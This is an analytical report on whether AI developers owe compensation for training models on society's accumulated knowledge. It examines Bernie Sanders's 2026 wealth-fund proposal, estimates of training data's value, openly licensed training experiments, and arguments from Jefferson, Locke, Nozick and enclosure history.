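# Do AI developers owe compensation for the value they draw from society's accumulated knowledge?

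## The claim, its five premises and the terms it uses

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ("developers" in this report) train AI models on enormous amounts of writing, code, images and sound, and sell access to the models. Most of that material comes from people the developers never employed or paid. Whether developers owe those people, or society at large, something in return is partly an old question about private profit and inherited knowledge. In 2026 it also became a practical political question in the United States.

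The best-known statement of the case is *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times opinion piece by US senator Bernie Sanders, published on 1 June 2026. Sanders wrote that AI is "built on our collective intelligence", meaning books, songs, journalism, code, scientific research, conversations and ideas "spanning generations". He argued that technology companies had fed all this into their models "without permission, without acknowledgment, without compensation", so the creative work of millions of people "has essentially been stolen". He proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. On 18 June he introduced the proposal as a bill, announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

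Sanders also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that AI models learned from our "collective experience, knowledge" and the "learnings of humanity". Altman did say this, on Tucker Carlson's show on 10 September 2025, but he was answering a different question. In the transcript at Singju Post, Carlson asks what moral framework has gone into ChatGPT. Altman recalls a lunch-table conversation in which one person compared training to the way a human learns from books, and another said it was more like training "the collective of all of humanity", with good and bad perspectives together. He then says the line that Sanders quoted. Fortune (2025) also reported the remark as a reply about morality. Altman is in a position to know what goes into a model, so his remark is good evidence on that point. But he and Carlson did not discuss money, and he did not concede that developers owe a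 debt.

A month after Sanders, Cameron Armstrong (2026) used the same remark by Altman for a similar purpose in *The Private Capture of Public Genius*. Armstrong starts with AT&T's 1956 agreement to open its patents to other American firms, then asks what today's AI laboratories have built on. He compares Altman's remark with OpenAI's statement that it relies primarily on publicly available information, and with Anthropic's attempt to assemble a central library of "all the books in the world". He concludes that the models' abilities come from "the self-expression of every person".

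"Genius theft" is shorthand for the charge that developers extract private value from knowledge so widely spread that no one person could claim it. *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) makes a milder version of the charge. It lists generative AI among "extractive institutions", a term for arrangements that let a few people draw wealth from the many, and calls for royalties for creative workers. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* goes further and describes technology billionaires as "robbing humanity". The industry has also come to use the word "theft" rather loosely. Wright (2026), in *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else*, reported that a Chinese robotics start-up had accused OpenAI of copying its AI systems and stealing the cosmic look of its website. The label doesn't settle whether the charge is right, so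 the argument behind it has to be examined premise by premise.

### How training uses data

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights. A program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feeds the model a stretch of them, and compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token with the actual text. The error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. If the text is "water boils at a hundred degrees" and the model gave "degrees" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6. With a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. The program adjusts the weights very slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The weights come to encode the boiling point of water, which nobody enters as a fact, along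 with grammar, the conventions of legal prose and the syntax of programming languages, because all of these help predict the next token.

The result is a base model, which developers then train further to behave in particular ways. Altman also mentioned this stage to Carlson, saying that OpenAI has written rules, the "model spec", for which questions ChatGPT should answer and how. Developers use example answers and human ratings for this training, and in mathematics and coding they use problems whose solutions a computer can check. The finished model can sometimes reproduce long passages of its training data, but it holds no record of which document changed which weight, which makes it hard to divide up a payment.

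Developers license some of their training data. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an August 2025 column, noted that Axios and News Corp had struck deals with OpenAI over their journalism. Developers buy other material. Landymore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models*, described companies buying old printed books, training their models on the contents and destroying the copies. A second-hand purchase pays the bookseller but not the author.

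Much more is under copyright and came with no licence. Many of its owners have sued. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, put the number of such cases in the United States at 142, and he is helping to argue eight of them. Developers also use what people put online for free, such as Wikipedia edits, product reviews, answers on programming forums and open-source code. Sanders referred to these contributions too when he introduced his bill, speaking of "every tweet that you send out" (Fortune, 2026). Anyone may freely copy older works in the public domain, whose copyright has run out. Developers also pay contractors to write model answers, grade outputs or devise hard problems in their own fields.

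These kinds overlap. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes down something original, so the writer of an unpaid forum answer normally still owns it but has given the platform or the public some permission to use it. People often disagree about whether that permission covers training.

### Three possible creditors

A developer might train a model on a page from a recent physics textbook that explains why heat flows from hot things to cold ones. The author or publisher owns the sentences. The explanation may follow one that a teacher once worked out for free on a public forum. The physics goes back to Sadi Carnot and Rudolf Clausius in the nineteenth century, and the English language has no particular author. Three groups could claim compensation: the owners of identifiable works, the people who shared material freely, and society as a whole, including past generations.

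Recent proposals differ slightly in how they separate what is owed to individual creators from what is owed to everyone. In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that AI developers extract value from copyright owners and also from "the broader commons of our shared humanity", by which they mean our conversations, faces and voices. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership*, from RadicalxChange, an organisation that designs new forms of property and voting, separates "data equity", a stake for the people whose work trains the models, from "public equity", a stake for everybody. The case for data equity is that a company used a particular person's work without paying for it. The broader case for public equity is that society bears the risks of AI without sharing in the gains, and that private monopolies put their assets to poor use.

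The owners of identifiable works already have a body of law, lawyers and a licensing market. Some have won money, as in the settlement over books that a court gave final approval to in July 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Developers still contest the principle. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus defends its acquisition and use of training data as fair use. The forum teacher and the heirs of Clausius have nothing comparable to what these owners have. Most of what follows concerns people in their position and the society they represent.

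### Some terms from economics

A good is *non-rival* if one person can use it without leaving less for others. A tune is non-rival, since any number of people can whistle it at once, but a sandwich is not. A good is *excludable* if its supplier can keep out people who do not pay, as a cinema does at the door. A good can be both non-rival and excludable, like a film on a streaming service. A *public good* is non-rival and non-excludable. Street lighting is a familiar example, and Pythagoras's theorem is a purer one.

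Training makes non-rival use of its material. A forum post is still on the forum after a developer copies it, which is one reason "theft" describes training poorly. But access to the finished model is excludable, because the developer can charge for an account. Developers therefore draw on knowledge that is largely open to all and sell access to what they make from it. Much of the resentment comes from this contrast, though a cookbook publisher also sells a product based on shared knowledge, on a smaller scale.

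A *spillover* is a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for the activity behind it, as when passers-by enjoy someone's front garden. Developers receive spillovers from centuries of writers and scientists, and may produce some themselves. *Consumer surplus* is the gap between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. Someone who would pay $15 for an umbrella in a downpour but gets it for $5 has a surplus of $10.

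A *commons* is a resource that a group of people share and look after together, such as a community garden. Wikipedia is a *knowledge commons* that volunteers write, correct and protect from vandals, and that anyone may read. Reading it doesn't use it up, but unlike Pythagoras's theorem, it would decay if the volunteers stopped maintaining it.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the case that Sanders and Armstrong make loosely can be put more strictly.

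1. The value of AI models depends on accumulated knowledge: the facts, ideas, methods, language and recorded works that past and living people have produced, whether or not anyone owns them.
2. Developers did not pay for it.
3. Whoever profits in this way owes something, whether for theft, as heir to a common stock, or out of fairness.
4. The debt has not already been repaid.
5. It is possible to assign the debt to someone and to measure it.

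If all five hold, developers owe compensation.

Few would dispute, after Altman's remark, that models depend on human knowledge. The extent of that dependence is less settled, because developers also contribute computing power, engineering and research. The more of a model's value comes from those contributions, the smaller any debt. The claim that developers did not pay is true of most of the material, except for what they licensed, bought or commissioned.

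Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. A plumber who mends a boiler profits from thermodynamics, standard screw threads and arithmetic without having paid anyone for them, and most people would agree that he owes nothing for them. Unless something sets developers apart from the plumber, the first two premises show only that everyone with a job is in debt to everyone else. The difference might be scale, the copying of whole works, or the prospect that the product will replace the people whose work went into it. Each of these needs an argument, and Sanders only hints at them.

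The grounds named in the premise also imply different debts. If developers stole, they should return what they took, or what they gained by it, to the people they took it from. If knowledge is a common inheritance, everyone is due a share of what it yields, including people who wrote none of it. Fairness in the sense of fair play (those who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme should share its burdens) suggests a smaller debt, perhaps a contribution to maintaining Wikipedia and the other commons that developers rely on.

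Sanders uses two of these grounds within a few paragraphs. He says the work "has essentially been stolen", and later that AI is being built on "a public resource far more valuable than oil". The two grounds do not fit together well. If writers and musicians are the victims of a theft, a fund that pays every American the same dividend gives most of the money to people who lost little. The comparison with oil fits his remedy better, since Norway and Alaska share out oil revenue. But oil is rival, meaning that a barrel one company pumps is gone for everyone else. Someone who wants to charge for knowledge in the same way has to explain what the public gives up when a developer uses it.

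One reply to premise 4 is that the public has already received enough in return. A person who would pay $60 a month for a chatbot but uses a free version gets $60 a month in consumer surplus, which may well exceed any reasonable price for a few hundred old forum posts. Lawyers use the term "set-off" for deducting a benefit like this from what is owed. The argument is weaker for contributors who never use the product, and it fails for those who have died.

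President Trump made the most prominent version of the practical objection, which bears on premise 5, at an AI summit in Washington in July 2025. As Axios quoted him, AI has to be able to use "that pool of knowledge" without thousands of contract negotiations. Axios took his main point to be that the United States would otherwise fall behind China. This objection concerns the difficulty of negotiating each payment, not whether developers owe anything, and a lump sum paid into a fund would avoid the negotiations. But the fund would still have to belong to someone. Sanders appeals to the knowledge "of mankind" but would pay Americans. The Jacobin essay on humanity's ownership of AI stresses that the training data came from all over the world, and on that view a national dividend would leave out most of the people who are owed compensation.

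### Compensation, tax and gift

Compensation is what one party owes another for something it took, damaged or gained, and the size of the loss or gain sets the amount. A driver who dents a parked car, for example, owes its owner the repair, even if the owner is rich and the driver is poor. A tax doesn't depend on a loss or gain of this kind. A government with the authority to tax can set the rate by ability to pay and spend the proceeds on whatever it judges the public to need. Unlike either, a gift is voluntary.

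Proposals for AI tend to mix compensation with other aims. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie's AI Wealth Fund Idea Don't Hold Up* (2026) finds three reasons in Sanders's piece: payment for the human work that went in, voting shares to steer the companies, and revenue for the public. Only the first is compensation. The other two would be just as attractive if a developer had paid for every word of its training data. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who propose a similar tax paid in shares, want it to "compensate injured creators alongside the broader public", and also to help displaced workers, reduce discrimination and counter the concentration of wealth. In a shorter version of their proposal, excerpted on TaxProf Blog (2026), the public would be "paid back for all the data that was rightfully theirs". This wording presents the tax as repayment of a debt, but a reader can support the tax without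 accepting that developers owe one.

Others argue for sharing AI's rewards without claiming that developers owe a debt for society's knowledge. Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier call taxation "the standard way to share private rewards" with the society behind them. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they favour a tax on energy use, which they describe as making AI companies pay for the disruption they cause. That charge is for AI's effects, so it would be the same whatever a model had learned from.

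Their own example of a better model, the Swiss system Apertus, helps distinguish the claims. Its makers used appropriately licensed data, so the owners of identifiable works should have little to claim from them. An energy tax would apply to Apertus at the same rate per kilowatt-hour as to any other model. A claim on behalf of society's inheritance, if it is sound at all, would also apply to Apertus, because no licence covers the German language or the laws of heat.

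When AI developers talk about sharing their wealth, they usually don't describe it as repaying a debt. Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others favour spreading the gains later because they fear a popular rebellion and very high unemployment. A company can hold that view without believing it owes anyone compensation. An internal Anthropic memo from 2021, which RadicalxChange describes and which became public through a lawsuit, went further and proposed paying "data producers" a fraction of the profits from the models they had helped to train, in proportion to their contributions. Amodei took the idea seriously in his margin notes. Five years later, according to RadicalxChange, no AI company had built or publicly proposed such a scheme.

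## How much of a model's value comes from human knowledge

Developers would have no language model to sell without human writing, so the first premise is plainly true in one sense. But some critics make a stronger claim, that human knowledge accounts for most of a model's value. If true, that would justify a much larger debt, but it needs a different kind of evidence.

### The cost of writing it all again

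In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write from scratch the training data of 64 large language models (LLMs) released between 2016 and 2024. They counted words and ignored quality because developers usually disclose how much text they used but not which text. They assumed that a writer earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, and produces 30 words a minute, an unhurried typing speed that still leaves no time to think. They acknowledge in a footnote that their own paper took "considerably longer" than the roughly two hours this speed implies. At these rates, a 70,000-word novel takes 1.6 days of nonstop typing and costs $150.

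They compared these sums with the cost of training each model, which covers chips, electricity and, for a few models, the salaries of research staff. They estimate that the data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training, and 300 times as much for GPT-4. Even at these wages, three of the ten companies they looked at would have had to spend more than a year's revenue on their data.

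For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, the published ratio of text cost to training cost is 6,000, well outside that range. The figure can be roughly reproduced. At 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, each word costs about 0.21 cents, so a trillion words cost $2.14 billion. DeepSeek reported training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would cost $31.7 billion if each token counts as a word. It put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, which gives a ratio of roughly 5,700, close to the published one.

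The calculation overstates the ratio in two ways. It counts each token as a word, but many tokens are only pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, the text would cost about $24 billion and the ratio would drop to around 4,200. DeepSeek's $5.6 million also leaves out the experiments before the final run, so the company's real spending was higher. But the wage assumption understates the ratio by far more. At that wage, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* would cost $85,560, while the publisher invested $32 million in the fifteenth edition. At *Britannica*'s cost per word, DeepSeek's text would cost about $12 trillion.

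### Cost, price and contribution

The $12 trillion figure is Kandpal and Raffel's estimate of *replacement cost*, meaning what someone would have to spend to recreate an equally useful dataset. Nobody would pay that much for training data, which suggests that the figure doesn't measure what the data are worth to a developer. Kandpal and Raffel mention that one could instead look at the market price or at the benefits the data bring.

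The cost of writing *Britannica*, its resale price and its value as training data differ widely. It cost $32 million to write, but a used set often sells for a few hundred dollars or less. If a developer added it to training data that already included Wikipedia and many textbooks, the model might improve so little that no test would detect the improvement.

The price is so far below the cost because text is non-rival. The publisher could recover its $32 million from all its buyers together, so no single buyer had to cover it. Many people who answered questions on programming forums had already got what they wanted (thanks, a reputation, a bug fixed) before any developer copied their answers. A replacement-cost estimate assigns the whole expense of the work to one later user. By the same reasoning, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would each owe the full amount for the same web pages, and so would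 every search engine. The estimate shows how much human effort developers obtained for almost nothing, but it is less useful for setting what they owe.

Others have nevertheless read Kandpal and Raffel's cost figures as a statement about value. Williams's *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) cites the figures and restates them as a claim that the training materials are responsible for most of the models' value and that the work inside companies like OpenAI is incidental by comparison. Mike the Mad Biologist's blog post *AI and Theft* similarly treats the people who generated the data as both "the real value" and "the real cost". This inference doesn't hold, because an input's share of the cost can differ from its share of the value. A bridge may cost ten thousand times as much as a taxi that crosses it, but few people would credit the bridge with 99.99 percent of the fare.

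Williams also points out that AI companies reuse the same public collections, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. This reuse is a good reason to think the collections are essential. But if every company has the same archive, the archive can't be why customers pay more for one company's model than for another's.

### When each input can claim the whole product

Suppose a model is worth $100 million and that making it takes only data and compute, meaning the chips and electricity used in training. The model can't be made without both, so the people who supply each can truthfully say that all its value depends on them. If both were paid on that basis, they would receive $200 million for a $100 million product. Including engineers, who are also indispensable, would bring the total to $300 million.

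Data's share of the money depends on who counts as a party, even when the model stays the same. If data and compute count as one party each, an even split gives them $50 million each, as does the Shapley value, a rule for dividing joint gains. If the chip maker and the power company put in separate claims, data's share falls from a half to a third. If authors of books and authors of web pages then do the same, and the model cannot do without either, data's combined share goes back up to a half.

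Economists have another method for inputs that come in adjustable quantities, which is to pay each input according to what a little more of it would add. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's value is the square root of data multiplied by compute:

V = √(D × C)

With 100 units each of data and compute, the value is 100, and one more unit of data raises it by about 0.5. If all the data is priced at 0.5 a unit, data's share is 50. Compute's share is also 50, so the payments add up to the full 100. Each input has a definite share even though the value would be zero if either were missing.

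The result depends entirely on the formula. In this one, doubling both inputs doubles the value, which is why the payments match the total. If doubling both inputs more than doubled the value, the payments would exceed the total. Nobody has a reliable formula of this kind for a commercial AI model. The method also puts a price on a little more data for a developer that already has plenty, which is quite different from what Sanders or Williams mean when they say that AI is built on human knowledge.

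### What algorithms and later training add

There is good evidence that other inputs, such as algorithms and compute, matter a great deal. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives figures on how well successive Claude models predict text after *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of learning from text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

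In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Pretraining figures don't capture its effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes a larger gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about level after pretraining but scored 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored only 137. Small differences mean little because the testers did not use identical settings for every model, but the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is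 not small.

Much of this later training still draws on people. Experts write problems and model answers, and the model that attempts the problems has already learned language, mathematics and programming from human text. Yet a program that checks a proof or runs code can reward a solution that no person has written. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, using the rules people had invented but no human games. It beat the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Language models also learn some things by trial and error, but they start from human text.

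Synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training other models, still depends on human contributors, because the models that write it learned from people's work. Those people share in the authorship of the synthetic text, much as a novelist remains an author of a translated novel. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of openly licensed material, leaves out synthetic text partly because people had released such text under open licences after generating it with models trained on unlicensed work, and nobody had established that they were entitled to do so.

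The term "algorithmic progress" usually covers any improvement that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, including better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore describes the term as a bit of a misnomer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better recipes for building models. They took a published recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for six years of better recipes.

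Although data came out well ahead, this result doesn't isolate the share of value that comes from human knowledge, because the data did not improve mainly through better writing. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections drew on much larger scrapes of the web, and their makers used trained classifiers to pick out the most useful pages. Part of the twelvefold gain therefore belongs to the engineers who selected the text, and the experiment can't separate their work from the writers'.

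The two factors don't convert cleanly into percentages either. Dividing 12.0 by the sum of the two gives data a 76 percent share. But efficiency gains multiply, so logarithms are arguably more appropriate, and they give 66 percent. Both figures describe improvement since 2019 and exclude the value the 2019 text already had. Patel and Han add that better data might matter less for large models, and that better recipes helped mainly by making huge amounts of compute usable at all.

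This last point makes it hard to credit any input separately. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates it with invented numbers. "Mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each token, might save about 10 percent of the compute in a small training run but make a very large run four times as efficient. The extra gain would then depend on both the algorithm and the chips that made the large run possible.

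Estimates of how fast AI software is improving also vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts an older estimate of threefold, which covers pretraining up to 2023, with a newer one of 16- to 60-fold that includes later training. Because researchers don't yet agree on the overall rate, they are some way from dividing the credit for the improvement among programmers, authors and chip designers.

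### What developers actually spend

Developers' budgets offer one possible, though perhaps unreliable, way to estimate how much of a model's value comes from human knowledge. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed in October 2026, lists about $800 billion of commitments and shows that revenue now exceeds the company's compute costs. By comparison, Williams puts total payments to the people who built the commons in the low billions, most of it the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in the settlement over books. Williams acknowledges that AI companies also spend growing sums on proprietary training data, but those payments go to people who produce new material to order.

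These figures reflect bargaining power more than contribution. A chip maker can withhold its chips until a developer pays, but most people who wrote web pages could not stop developers from copying them, and often never learned that it had happened. If developers could copy chips as easily, they would pay much less for them. The low price of web text is therefore weak evidence that the text contributed little, just as a high replacement cost is weak evidence that it contributed most of the value.

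### Models trained on openly licensed text

The owners of unlicensed works are in a different position from society as a whole, because a developer can try to do without their works. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues tried this by assembling the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources that is either in the public domain or under a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. It includes research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, open-source code, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They left out sources whose licence information they did not trust, since people often repost copyrighted work under licences they have no right to grant.

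After filtering the text, they used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion adjustable weights. They compared the Comma models with others of the same size trained on the same amount of text, much of it unlicensed. The scores below are averages over eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

| Model | Openly licensed text only | Tokens in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
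| Comma v0.1-1T | Yes | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 7B | No | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 1 trillion | 54.5 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | Yes | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | No | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

Comma performs about as well as models from 2023 and early 2024 trained with similar resources. It does best on programming and academic knowledge. It is weak on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue, where the smaller Comma run scored 62.6 against Llama 1's 76.2. The researchers link this to a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports. Such material is apparently harder to find under open licenses than patents are.

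These comparisons reflect differences in how each team trained its model as well as differences in data. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment by training otherwise identical models on different collections. The model trained on the Comma data scored 40.8 on average, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored 43.7. At that scale, the better unlicensed text raised the average score by about three points.

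Scale is the main reason for caution. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some of their material up to 16 times. Qwen3 was trained on 18 times as many tokens as the larger Comma run and scored far higher, but it also used far more compute, so the gap can't be attributed to the text alone. These experiments don't show whether openly licensed text would be enough to train a frontier model of 2026. The supply of such text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

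Williams quotes a legal filing in which OpenAI said it would be impossible to train today's leading models without copyrighted materials. Comma is evidence against the idea that a useful model needs works whose owners have not agreed to their use. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, because most openly licensed text is also under copyright, and its owners have given permission in advance.

Because unlicensed text has a substitute, a rough valuation is also possible for this one group. If a developer can build a model with and without unlicensed works, the difference in what the two would earn is a sensible estimate of what those works add as a whole. A three-point gap on some tests doesn't give a dollar figure, but a developer selling both models could compare their earnings.

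The value of accumulated knowledge as a whole cannot be measured by comparing models trained with and without it. Research papers make up about a third of the text in Comma's main training mixture, and Stack Exchange makes up another 13 percent. Removing these, along with the court opinions, patent applications and novels by dead authors, would leave no second model to compare with Comma. The same is true of the Swiss model Apertus.

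### Necessity without a percentage

AI models depend on human knowledge in the sense that they could not have been built without it. This is as true of Comma as of Claude, so the first premise holds. But they also could not have been built without chips, electricity and engineers, and we cannot work out how to divide the proceeds from the fact that each was necessary.

No available measurement can estimate how much of a model's value humanity contributed. The 50 percent in Sanders's bill is not such an estimate, whether or not it is good policy. A company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars also can't infer from its costs that the human share must be small.

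Dependence on human knowledge does not by itself create a debt. Kandpal and Raffel, who favour compensation, acknowledge this objection with the example of a software engineer who earns a promotion thanks to a blog post. Few people would give the post's author part of the raise, even though it is clear who wrote the post.

Anyone who demands a percentage of AI profits therefore has to get the number some other way, such as through a negotiation, a court or a vote. Some claims don't need a percentage. If a courier steals a bicycle, the owner can demand it back without working out how much of the courier's income came from using it.

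## Whether using knowledge without payment is theft or enclosure

Training an AI model on a work leaves the work in place, whereas stealing a bicycle deprives its owner of it, so anyone who calls training theft has to explain what the contributor has lost.

In an August 1813 letter to Isaac McPherson, who had asked his opinion of a patent on flour-mill machinery, Thomas Jefferson argued that inventions cannot naturally be property. Ideas are hard to own, he wrote, because sharing one doesn't take it from the person who had it, just as someone who lights a candle from his "receives light without darkening me". Society may give inventors an exclusive right to the profits to encourage them, but nobody can complain if it doesn't. On this view, people can use an unpatented idea without wronging its inventor.

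American law also separates copying from theft. Paul Dowling shipped bootleg Elvis Presley records across state lines, and prosecutors charged him with transporting stolen goods as well as infringing copyright. The Supreme Court threw out the stolen-goods convictions in 1985, reasoning that an infringer does not "wholly deprive its owner of its use". The copyright convictions stood, so unlicensed copying can be illegal, and perhaps wrong, without being theft.

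An act can also be wrong without causing any loss. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a man who lets himself into your house while you are out and naps in your bed, wearing lint-free pyjamas and using his own sheets. You lose nothing and may never find out, but he has still wronged you, because it's your house. A novelist can make a similar complaint about a developer who copies her book without asking. But this argument only works where someone already has a right to keep others out. Novelists have that right over their books for a limited time, while nobody has it over the laws of heat.

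In *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989), the philosopher Edwin Hettinger asks why one person should be able to exclude others from something that everybody could use at once. He also doubts that authors' labour entitles them to the full market value of their work, since every author builds on earlier ones. He writes that the last person needed to lift a car does not deserve all the credit for lifting it. This argument counts against authors' claims to the full value of their work as well as developers'.

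Copyright protects expression, meaning particular words, images or code, but not facts, ideas or methods, however much work went into finding them. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a publisher had copied about 1,300 listings from a telephone company's directory. The Supreme Court ruled against the telephone company, holding that names and numbers in alphabetical order are not original and that the effort of collecting them made no difference.

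*Feist* is relevant to the most quoted accusation of 2026, which appears in a 92-page brief by news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft. A court unsealed the brief on 17 September, and Constantin (2026) describes it in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*. The publishers quote Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, who wrote that people would come to see large models' use of their work as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". In another document, he called it perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". Williams presents this as agreement from a Microsoft executive, but Constantin points out that Hecht is a research scientist, not a board member or the chief executive. Hecht's first remark is also a prediction about public opinion, which he could make without sharing the opinion.

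"Theft of labour" describes the complaint better than "theft of property", because many contributors care more about their unpaid effort than about who owns the text. But forced labour takes people's time against their will, for their whole lives in the case of slavery. A programmer who answered a stranger's question in 2014 gave the time willingly, years before any developer copied the answer. If the developer's gain is unfair, as it may be, the reason is how the gain is shared, because the developer didn't take the programmer's time.

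### Enough, and as good

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains a test for when someone may take from a common stock. A person who gathers acorns in an unowned wood makes them his own by his labour, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Locke adds that nobody else can feel injured when a man takes a long drink from a river, because they still have the whole river.

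A developer who copies a public archive and leaves it online meets Locke's condition of leaving "enough, and as good" for others more easily than the man in his example who drinks from a river, since the man removes a little water. The developer claims to own only the model, not the archive, and rivals can still train on the same pages.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick revised Locke's condition on acquiring property to ask whether taking something into ownership leaves other people worse off than if they could still use it freely. Someone who fences off the only water hole in a desert fails this test and may not charge what he likes. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals passes, even if he sells it only on his own terms, because everyone else can still buy the chemicals. An AI developer looks much more like the researcher than the owner of the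 water hole.

Nozick also explicitly excluded losses from competition. If I gather unowned materials and use them to make what you sell, your falling sales don't count against me. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator therefore has no complaint under his version. Many people would reject this exclusion, but then their objection is to the competition, and it would apply equally to a generator trained only on seventeenth-century engravings.

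This defence has two limits. First, Locke and Nozick were writing about things nobody owns, so a developer who copies a novel under copyright can't rely on the condition, just as a bicycle thief can't plead that he left plenty of other bicycles. Second, the defence assumes that the archive stays open. Nozick's verdict might change if the researcher's purchases caused the chemicals to disappear from the shops, and it might also change for a developer whose copying leads an archive to close.

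### What developers fence off

Williams makes the most detailed recent case that AI threatens shared knowledge in this way, using the history of English common land. A local lord owned the land, but villagers had rights to graze animals and gather firewood on it. Between roughly 1600 and 1800, landowners brought it under private control with hedges and ditches, and many of the villagers ended up working in factories. Williams acknowledges that the villagers had been desperately poor before enclosure and that some communities consented to it in hope of its rewards. He still sides with the historian E. P. Thompson, who called enclosure "class robbery".

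The legal scholar James Boyle applied the word "enclosure" to knowledge in *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003). He meant the growth of intellectual property: patents on genes and business methods, longer copyrights, and new European rights over databases. One traditional argument for enclosing land was that open pasture gets overgrazed. Boyle pointed out that this argument can't justify enclosing information, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The remaining argument for intellectual property is that it encourages people to create.

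Williams thinks AI fits the enclosure analogy better than Boyle's examples do, because it might destroy a way of life as well as transfer wealth. AI tools now produce submissions to Wikipedia and open-source projects faster than volunteers can check them. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models. Williams also cites a count of more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025.

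Williams concedes that the existing commons are "left untouched", at least "in a limited view", because developers build something new and seize nothing. He also concedes that AI gives back to the commons, including a "staggering array" of new mathematical results, so one could compare developers to fertiliser companies that make everyone's fields more productive. He replies that most research and scholarship is not for profit, while the sellers of AI are trying to amass fortunes. This reply is weak, because a fertiliser company that doubles farmers' harvests does not rob them by making a fortune. It may rob them if its product also poisons the stream, which is why the argument about spam is stronger.

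The analogy with enclosure fails because training an AI model doesn't by itself take away anyone's access to knowledge. Anyone can still read Wikipedia after a model has been trained on it. Enclosure was a disaster for villagers mostly because it shut them out of the pasture where they had grazed their cows.

Enclosure describes what happens after training better than it describes training itself. Vincent and Pham, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, use the term "quasi-enclosure", which they take from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. A programmer with a strange bug used to ask about it on Stack Overflow, where the answer stayed public. Now she asks a coding agent, and her question, failed attempts and eventual fix may all go to the AI developer's servers, where they help train the next model. Other programmers benefit from her work only through that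 model. Economists call a resource like this a club good, meaning that one member's use leaves no less for the others, but non-members can be excluded.

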